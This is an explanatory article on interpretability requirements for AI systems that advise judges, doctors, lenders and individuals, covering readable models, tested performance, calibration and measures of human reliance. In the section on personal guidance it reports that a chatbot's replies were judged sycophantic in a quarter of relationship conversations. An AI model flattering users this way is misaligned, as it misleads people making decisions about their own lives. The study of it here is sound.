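# Interpretability requirements for AI systems that advise human decision-makers

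## How AI advice reaches a decision, and what it means to rely on it

An AI adviser is a system that gives a recommendation, forecast or assessment to a person, who then makes the decision and is responsible for it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how such a system arrives at its outputs. An interpretability requirement is a rule about how interpretable an adviser must be before people may rely on it. A legislature can set such a rule, and so can an organization that buys the system, such as a hospital.

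AI advice almost always reaches a decision through the same steps. The adviser processes information about a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and returns a recommendation, with or without an explanation. The decision-maker then follows the recommendation or overrides it. The people served are those whose lives the decision affects. Sometimes they include the decision-maker, but often the person who has to judge the advice does not bear the consequences if it is wrong.

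### A judge, a doctor and a private dilemma

Judges in Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah, and in many counties in other US states, can consult a Public Safety Assessment when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The tool uses a fixed point system to turn nine factors about the defendant's age, criminal history, current charge and past court appearances into scores. Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions* lists two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a flag for violence. Local officials draw up a table that links the scores to suggested conditions of release. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from APPR, the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, the assessment does not recommend release or detention. The judge, who also has the evidence and the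 lawyers' arguments, makes the final decision.

Many doctors now put clinical questions to language models. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers such questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mainly about treatment. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are presumably least equipped to notice a wrong answer.

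Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied this kind of second opinion with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered a question alone and then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then uses a language model to write a reply with citations. The physician judged whether the cited sources supported the reply, and could then keep or change their first answer.

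People also ask chatbots for advice about their private lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. In about 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. In these cases the decision-maker is usually among the people served, and often no professional reviews the advice before the person acts on it. The chatbot also has only the user's account. When someone asks whether to leave a partner, the partner has a large stake in the decision but no part in the conversation. Anthropic classed Claude's replies as sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, in 25 per cent of relationship conversations and 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall. It later found that the rate in relationship conversations was half as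 high for a newer model.

### What an adviser can reveal

People use "transparency", "interpretability" and "explanation" almost interchangeably, but a rule that requires one may produce neither of the others. Transparency means disclosing the purpose, data, tested performance and limits of a system as a whole. A system is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output. An explanation is information someone receives about why the system gave a particular output.

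The Public Safety Assessment is strong on all of them. APPR discloses that the tool was developed from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, and it describes the studies that tested the tool. Anyone can work through the point system by hand. A sheet showing which factors raised a defendant's score would explain that score.

Other systems have only some of these qualities. A developer can publish thorough test results for a neural network whose workings nobody can follow step by step. That system is transparent but still a black box, a model that people cannot follow from input to output because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A language model will produce an explanation on request whether or not anyone can trace how it reached its answer. The Debevoise law firm's blog post *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) claims that such an explanation "almost certainly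 won't be accurate".

Official vocabulary is little help here because meanings vary, so anyone reading a law or a standard has to check which sense it uses. Debevoise limits "transparency" to telling people that they are dealing with an AI or its output. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2021), the US standards agency, uses "explainability" for how easily people can understand a model's operations and "interpretability" for whether its output supports a meaningful decision.

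Explanations themselves come in several kinds. Suppose an adviser recommends that a bank refuse a mortgage, and the loan officer wants to know why.

| Kind of explanation | What it gives the loan officer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The whole calculation, simple enough to follow | A scorecard deducts 30 points for each overdue account and refuses anyone below 600 |
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each part of the input contributed | Overdue accounts −40, existing debt −25, income +10 |
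| Similar cases | Past cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | Three earlier applicants with similar finances, two of whom defaulted |
| Counterfactual | A change in the facts that would have changed the output | "Had your income been £6,000 higher, the recommendation would have been to approve" |
| Written reasons | A justification in ordinary language | "Two accounts are overdue and the applicant already uses most of the available credit" |
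| Cited evidence | A source that the officer can open | A link to the missed payments in the credit file |
| Stated confidence | An estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right | "70 per cent confident" |

A readable model needs no separate explanation because the reader can see the calculation that produced the score. The other kinds in the table can accompany a black box. Stated confidence is the only one that gives no reason for the advice, just a hint about when to check it more closely.

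An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and verifiable if it lets the decision-maker check whether the advice is correct. Neither property implies the other. The link to the credit file is verifiable because the officer can open it and see whether the applicant missed the payments. It may still be unfaithful, because the model might have arrived at "refuse" from the applicant's postcode. The list of attributions could be faithful without helping the officer judge whether refusal is the right decision. Chanda and colleagues point to this gap in medical assistants, where an answer can cite relevant-looking sources without reflecting them.

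### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as adhering to a recommendation or overriding it, and treats trust as a subjective view of the whole system that builds up over time. At the end of a long shift, a doctor may follow software she doesn't trust, or she may override software she does trust because the stakes are high. A survey showing that users trust an adviser therefore doesn't show whether they follow its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system when they should.

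Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley called these two failures "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997, when writing about automation in general, as *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) recounts.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Overreliance is one of its results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites aviation and task monitoring for both forms. The second form is also easy to overlook in research. If a scan-reading program marks nothing and the radiologist therefore looks less carefully, a count of followed and overridden advice will not include the resulting mistake, because there is no recommendation on record.

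The usual hope in pairing a person with an AI is complementary performance, where the two together do better than either does alone. Schoeffer and colleagues set a lower bar and require only that the person improve on the AI's own results. To meet either standard, the person must in practice override the AI's advice when doing so improves the decision.

### One hundred cases

Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A decision-maker who sees only the recommendations follows 72 of the 80 right ones and overrides 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Overriding a wrong yes-or-no recommendation always gives the right answer, so 78 decisions are correct. Now suppose the adviser explains each recommendation. On the same cases, the decision-maker follows 78 of the right recommendations and overrides 3 of the wrong ones, so 81 decisions are correct.

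| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 72 | 78 |
| Right advice, overridden | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 14 | 17 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 81 |

Accuracy rose by three points while the decision-maker became worse at catching errors, stopping 15 per cent of them instead of 30. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would call the explanation a success. It might even pass as complementary performance, since the adviser alone gets 80 right and the pair now gets 81. (The person alone would also have to score below 81.)

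A formula from Schoeffer and colleagues shows where the gain came from. Let *p* be the adviser's accuracy and *A* the share of all recommendations that the person follows. Someone who follows that share blindly, with no idea which recommendations are right, can expect an accuracy of

*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

Without the explanation, the person followed 86 recommendations, correct and incorrect combined, and the formula gives 71.6 per cent. The actual figure was 78 per cent, so the person's sense of which advice to follow added 6.4 points. With the explanation, the person followed 95 recommendations and the formula gives 77 per cent, but the person's sense of which advice to follow added only 4 points. Following more advice therefore added 5.4 points and poorer selection subtracted 2.4, for a net gain of 3 points.

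With the explanation, the person overrode the AI less often but was right in a larger share of those cases (3 of 5, compared with 6 of 14 without it). The person has become more reluctant to override, but not necessarily worse at spotting errors. The explanation prevents six needless overrides and lets through three more errors, so it does net harm if following a wrong recommendation is more than twice as harmful as overriding a right one.

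As AI advisers improve, accuracy becomes a poorer measure of whether the human check works. If the adviser is right in 98 cases out of 100, a person who never overrides it scores 98 and a person who catches every error scores 100, so their scores are almost the same. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that tests must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. In a similar real result, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that written explanations raised people's accuracy because people followed more advice, not because they caught more errors.

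The 100 cases don't show what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who follows correct advice after independently reaching the same answer has gained nothing from it. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice. Some then look only at cases where the two disagree, and count how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who were right reject wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found an answer-first design in 20 of their 22 studies. But Schoeffer and colleagues note that in much real work the advice arrives with the case, and nobody makes an independent judgement first. A court or hospital that wants to know whether its staff rely on an adviser appropriately will therefore often have no initial answers to compare with their final decisions.

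### Five views of what to require

There are five main views about what an adviser should have to show:

- High-stakes advice should come from readable models, so that nobody has to take a separate explanation on faith.
- Tested results matter more than explanations, and an adviser that demonstrably improves outcomes may remain a black box.
- Advice must come with reasons that the decision-maker, or the person affected, can check and contest.
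- A language model can give a plausible account that differs from what produced its answer, so researchers must examine its internal computations.
- Advice about trade-offs contains value judgements, which must be open to view and set by the people they affect.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, namely whether advisers' explanations are true, whether they help people make better decisions, and how anyone could test either. The rest is about whose values the advice should reflect when a decision benefits some people at the expense of others.

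## The view that high-stakes advice should come from readable models

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that courts, hospitals and lenders should use readable models instead of attaching explanations to black boxes.

### The trouble with explanations added afterwards

Rudin objects to explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box. If the simple model matched the black box in every case, it could replace it. So if the black box is worth keeping, the two must differ somewhere. If they agree in, say, 90 per cent of cases, then in the other 10 per cent the judge or doctor gets reasons for an answer that the black box did not give. She can't tell which cases those are, so she has to doubt the reasons in all of them.

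Two models can also agree on the answer and differ in how they reach it. Most tools that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in US data. An imitation could therefore reproduce a tool's predictions fairly well by using race, and its explanation of a high score could be that the person is black, even if the tool never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool widely used in US courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

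COMPAS also illustrates some practical problems. Its scores don't account for how serious the current charge is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. The tool needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 per cent if the tool needed only three pieces.

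Rudin's logical argument applies only to explanations that try to imitate a whole model, so it is narrower than her slogan, "Explanations must be wrong." A counterfactual, like the one about the mortgage applicant's income, claims much less, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the income and running the model again. It can be true and still leave out nearly everything. Rudin replies that a counterfactual isn't enough for high-stakes decisions. A loan officer who has information that the model lacks, such as that the applicant is about to lose her job, cannot tell from the counterfactual how far to adjust the recommendation.

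### How readable models work

CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced the following model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years.

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
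3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

That is the whole model. A 30-year-old with five prior offences fails the first two tests and meets the third, so the prediction is arrest. According to Rudin, the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward County data. CORELS keeps it short by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules,

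where *λ* sets the price of a rule. At *λ* = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one error per 100 cases to stay in.

The Public Safety Assessment is a points score. Rudin gives a smaller example that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. Prior arrests add at most three points, being 18 to 24 at release adds one, and being 40 or older subtracts one.

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
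|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man of 22 with no prior arrests gets no points for arrests and one for his age, so his risk of arrest is 50 per cent. At 30 he would score 0 and his risk would be 26.9 per cent, and at 45 it would be 11.9 per cent. Each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. An algorithm chose both the facts and the points from data, though a human could have written the same scorecard. A judge can see that the scorecard ignores a serious illness, for example, and can take the illness into account without counting anything twice.

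A generalized additive model is more flexible. It has the form

score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

where *b* is a starting value, each *x* is one fact about the person and each *f* is a curve that the algorithm fits to the data. To explain a prediction, one reads a value off each curve and adds them up. A straight line would force the risk to change by the same amount with every year of age. A curve can fall and then level off, which is what Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects for reoffending. Some versions add terms for pairs of facts, and a heat map can display each of those.

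### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions. On one dataset a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The team still decided against using the networks on patients.

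The team was worried because another system, less accurate but readable, had learned from the same kind of data that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that when the team took this to the project's doctors, they thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below the average. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that learned from these records could have advised hospitals to send asthmatic patients home, even though they had survived because hospitals gave them intensive care.

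The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect them to confirm it. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it either. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care, so the dangerous rule made the predictions more accurate. The team could have repaired the network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they could not know how many similar patterns it contained. Perhaps pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, and the network would rate them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma directly.

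Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 pneumonia patients. It reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees (a black box that adds up many small decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern was visible again, and an expert could delete it or redraw its curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. Whether such a pattern is an error depends on the decision. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under their usual care.

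A sceptic could accept that a readable model exposed the problem but argue that the advice could still come from a black box. A hospital could train a readable model alongside its black box, only to look for such problems. Caruana responds by asking what else the black box has learned that the readable model missed.

### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Rudin disputes the common assumption that readable models predict less accurately, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. Her argument builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. If the set of models whose accuracy is within a small margin of the best is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one.

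*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which some accurate models are also simple. It assumes that every complex model has a simple model within a small distance *δ*. The argument considers the set of all sufficiently accurate models and picks complex models from it that are at least 2*δ* apart, choosing only those whose neighbours within *δ* are all in the set too. Each of these neighbourhoods contains a simple model, so the number of models that are both simple and accurate grows with the number of neighbourhoods that fit in the set.

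When outcomes are noisy, many different models can be about equally accurate. Whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends on a great deal that no file records, so even the best model makes many mistakes, and many others do almost as well. Recognising a chair in a photograph involves much less noise. Rudin therefore expects readable models to match black boxes on noisy problems, but less so on other problems. In one example, a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they had not expected a readable model to be good enough. An additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

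The argument makes readable models likely in some fields but does not guarantee one for any given problem. It depends heavily on the assumption that simple models can be nearly as accurate as complex ones, and usually the only way to find out is to try building one. Equally accurate models can also give different predictions for the same person, so two courts with equally good scorecards might rate the same defendant differently.

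### What readability costs in accuracy

Recent evidence on tabular data (data in rows and columns) is mixed. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, evaluated a new generation of additive models, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, regard the result as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Results on large public leaderboards are less favorable. The figures below show each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset, so lower is better.

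| Leaderboard | Top-ranked black box | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| TabArena, June 2025 | 6.4% | 14.4% (additive) |
| BeyondArena, yes-or-no and category predictions, October 2026 | 9.7% | 31.0% (linear) |
| BeyondArena, numerical predictions, October 2026 | 3.5% | 24.5% (linear) |

The additive model in *TabArena* (2025) is an Explainable Boosting Machine, a close relative of the pneumonia model. Its rating implies that the top-ranked model would beat it on about five datasets in six. A gap of 14.4 per cent is roughly the difference between 20 mistakes and 17. The BeyondArena figures come from *TabAbax* (2026). They are too harsh a test of Rudin's claim, because the only readable models on that list are linear ones, which Rudin considers too simple for most problems.

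The leading models for tabular data are now tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train on huge numbers of tables so that they need little or no further training on a new one. *TabTune* (2025) puts their advantage over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy, while *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), a smaller test on four datasets, found a gain of typically under 1 point. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. That claim is now hard to defend for tables in general, but it may still hold where the data are noisiest. *TabAbax* lists noisy data with weak signals as a possible weakness of its own foundation model.

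How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the problem. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy where many features interact at once but stay competitive on small tables. An organisation also can't assume that any one readable method is the best available. When Billa and colleagues compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, additive models were among the best at predicting numbers, but no method was reliably ahead on yes-or-no questions.

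An accurate additive model may still not be very readable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the fitted shapes are often too jagged for an expert to check against what she knows. His alternative allows only smooth bumps. On six benchmarks, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with paired terms.

Other researchers keep the neural network and make part of it readable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) rebuilt the last step of a foundation model so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. The rebuilt model was about as accurate as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer using it could see that a forecast of default rests mainly on, say, five earlier borrowers, but not why the network treats those five as similar to the applicant.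 *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a technique that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. It was slightly less accurate than boosted trees on one dataset and as accurate on two others.

For images, the main evidence is older and comes from researchers who build readable networks themselves. Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the typical head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports the same result. Here too, how the network judges similarity remains hard to follow.

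### Whether people catch a readable model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same flats, the same eight facts about each flat and the same predictions. Only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two facts or all eight, and people saw either its formula or just its output. The two-fact formula was

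price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw this short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box, although participants would on average have done better by accepting its predictions.

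The last flat, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, was chosen to draw a bad estimate from the formula. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high for such a flat. People who could see a formula corrected this estimate less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

The researchers think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with a formula then did no worse than the others. The harm returned in the fourth experiment, but it essentially disappeared when people were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. Models with fewer features may not help much with this kind of checking. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature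 attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features affected people's ability to tell which model was more accurate.

The participants were lay people pricing flats, and a doctor with a familiar risk score might be more alert. The researchers, however, spotted the flaw by reading the formula, where $350,000 per bathroom stands out, and designed the trap around it. The pneumonia team caught the asthma rule in much the same way, before any patient was at risk. Readability seems to help most when experts have time to study a model in advance. A court or hospital that adopts a readable model would probably still need to flag unusual cases for its staff, or ask them for their own estimate first.

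### Questions without a readable model

The scorecard and the pneumonia model each answer one fixed question from a fixed list of facts, and building each one required records of many past cases with known outcomes. Many of the questions people ask language models do not fit this form. A doctor describes a patient in a paragraph and asks what to try next, or someone asks whether to leave a partner. No readable model can answer such questions comparably well. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate in language and vision, and attributes this to the lack of noise in those problems.

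That diagnosis fits understanding language better than giving advice. Whether a treatment will work is about as uncertain as whether someone will reoffend, so by Rudin's reasoning a simple model might predict it as well as a complex one, if anyone has the data to build it. Medicine already has hundreds of points-based risk scores. A language model could extract the relevant facts from a patient's notes and leave the risk estimate to a score that the doctor can work through by hand. The model might misread the notes, but a doctor can check a few facts against a file far more easily than she can check a neural network.

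Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Either rule would put pressure on companies that sell secret risk scores for courts, but a hospital could still use a language model for open-ended questions, because there is no readable model to compare it with.

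## The view that tested results matter more than explanations

When the best black box is more accurate than any readable model, requiring a readable model means accepting more mistakes, which in medicine can include missed diagnoses. The philosopher Alex John London made this objection in 2019 and called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He argues that people may rely on an AI adviser if tests show that it works for the decision in question, even if nobody can explain how. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable. It identifies London as the figurehead of the side that says explainability isn't necessary, and finds no sign that the two sides are converging.

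Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically that the best explainable model cannot beat the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all possible models. This is true but fairly weak, because developers rarely find the best possible model, and limiting complexity sometimes leads them to one that performs better on new data.

### Treatments nobody could explain

London's argument starts with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They had good grounds for using both because patients got better.

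Theories about mechanism have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those taking the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most have a plausible theory behind them.

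London accepts that some explanations deserve trust. Engineers can reliably explain why a bridge will hold because they understand the forces and materials almost completely. Medical knowledge of causes is patchier, so a good trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation. A readable model can even lead to mistakes. If it links a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of hospital readmission, a doctor can see the link but not its cause, or whether acting on it would help anyone.

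Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because complex tools can fail in ways that the user has to control. They also see an unexplained treatment as a gap in knowledge that should be closed rather than a standard for AI to follow. But radiographers learn how a type of machine works and fails, not why it produced a particular image, and thorough testing could give users of an AI adviser similar knowledge. The editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* reports a compromise from Pierce and colleagues, in which accuracy is enough for treating today's patient and explanations matter mainly for improving the care of future ones.

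### Explanations of a single case

London holds that explanations are often unnecessary. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that explanations can also fail the decision-maker. According to Cinà and colleagues' account of the argument, explanations can help people study how a model behaves across many cases, but a doctor considering a single patient often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on unsupported intuition.

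Heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the output, show how an explanation can mislead. A doctor who sees a kidney lit up may assume that the model detected a kidney, but the map shows only where the model found something important, not what it found. Researchers who tested such maps on chest X-rays in 2022 concluded that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

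Cinà and colleagues reply that images are the hardest case, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike an entry in a patient's record. If the explanation for a warning lists body mass index and glucose, a doctor can judge whether those are sensible grounds. She might also notice that a lab result she finds worrying did not affect the warning. This seems right, provided the explanation accurately reflects how the system produced the warning.

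### What testing has to include

A test score from the developer would not satisfy London, who wants regulators to confine each system to tasks on which it has proved accurate. A full version of the view requires five things in place of explanations:

- Trials of the decision itself. These compare what happens to people when decision-makers have the adviser and when they don't. Accuracy on stored cases is not enough, because a doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice.
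- Results for each group. An adviser that is right for 92 per cent of 950 patients and 52 per cent of another 50 is right for 90 per cent overall. The overall figure hides the fact that, on a yes-or-no question, it is barely better than a coin toss for the 50.
- Calibrated confidence, so that "70 per cent sure" means what it appears to mean.
- Monitoring after release, to catch any loss of accuracy.
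- A stated range of use. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and London wants the same for AI, with developers looking for the point at which accuracy breaks down.

Group results are harder to obtain than they seem. With only 50 patients, the margin of error on that 52 per cent is about 14 points either way, so the hospital could not yet tell whether the adviser was nearly useless or moderately good for these patients.

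### Seven out of ten

An adviser is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of ten forecasts that it makes at 70 per cent, about seven should come true. In general, for every level of confidence *p*,

P(correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Ten forecasts at 70 per cent are too few to check whether an adviser is well calibrated. With a perfectly calibrated adviser, exactly seven would come true only about 27 per cent of the time, and five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. With 400 such forecasts, the share that came true would usually fall within 5 percentage points of 70 per cent.

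Researchers often summarise the errors as expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose an adviser gives 60 answers at 90 per cent confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80 per cent. It gives another 40 at 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60 per cent. The gaps are 10 points and 0, and the weighted average is 6 points.

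A calibrated adviser can still be unhelpful. If it is right in 80 cases out of 100 and reports 80 per cent confidence every time, it has no calibration error, but its confidence scores don't show which 20 cases to check.

Language models are often overconfident or underconfident, depending on the task. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, which were 88 per cent confident on average and right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Newer models also err in both directions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems at 62 per cent on average, and solved nine. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026)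 found that models underestimated how often cancer trials would be completed. Their average forecasts ranged from 66 to 71 per cent, while 75 per cent of the trials finished.

Badly calibrated confidence scores may still rank cases usefully. The mathematical model solved 3 of the 8 problems to which it gave 80 to 89 per cent confidence, but only 2 of the 42 to which it gave 50 to 59 per cent. If records of past outcomes exist, developers can adjust the scores to match them. The records must come from the same task, because a model's confidence may be too high on one task and too low on another.

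A more accurate adviser can still be worse at signalling which of its answers may be wrong. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with a system called Jev on medical questions. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors and Jev made 346. But GPT-6 Sol was at least 90 per cent confident in 76 per cent of its errors, compared with 14 per cent for Jev. A doctor who double-checked only the answers below 90 per cent confidence would have missed 180 of GPT-6 Sol's errors and 48 of Jev's.

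### Right once or right every time

Even a high score on a large test can mislead if the model answers each question only once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

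The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a set correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in all. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its ordinary score on that question is 83 per cent. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers, and only 5 leave out the wrong one, so its chance of four correct answers is 33 per cent. The researchers multiplied the chances for the four variants to get the score for the set.

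The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent on whole sets. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get about 61 per cent of whole sets right (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is higher because errors cluster, and a model gets some questions wrong every time. Among the top twelve models, most sets with any failure had failures on just one of the four variants, so a model that answered one version of a question correctly could still fail on a near copy.

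These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Misread images caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Human raters, working alone, got 91 per cent of the original questions right, but nobody measured how consistent people are across repeats and variants, so a doctor might do no better than the models.

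An AI adviser can be called "tested" only for the model version and setting used in the test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81 per cent on whole sets when it reasoned at length and 63 per cent when it reasoned briefly. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their evaluation, Google withdrew an older model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and redirected requests to its successor. A hospital that had spent a year testing the older model would have had to start again with the new one.

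### When conditions change

An AI system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development. But at a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the results of AI trials transfer less well than those of drug trials, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city.

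Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the training data and the algorithm's quality, and that an explainable model can fail in the same way. They are surely right about the Thai case. Explaining the grades would not have made the photographs brighter, and a short trial at the hospital would have exposed the problem. But relying on trials means testing at every site, which is expensive. The failure was also easy to see because grades were missing. If the lighting had produced wrong grades instead, staff would have found out only by comparing the grades with later diagnoses, which someone would have to keep collecting.

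### Reasons that will not last

Suppose a tool rates defendants without a phone number as likely to miss court, and it does well in tests because the court reminds people of hearings by phone. If the court switches to letters, lacking a phone number no longer predicts a missed hearing. Monitoring would reveal the problem after some months of bad advice, but anyone who knew what the tool relied on could have predicted it when the court made the switch.

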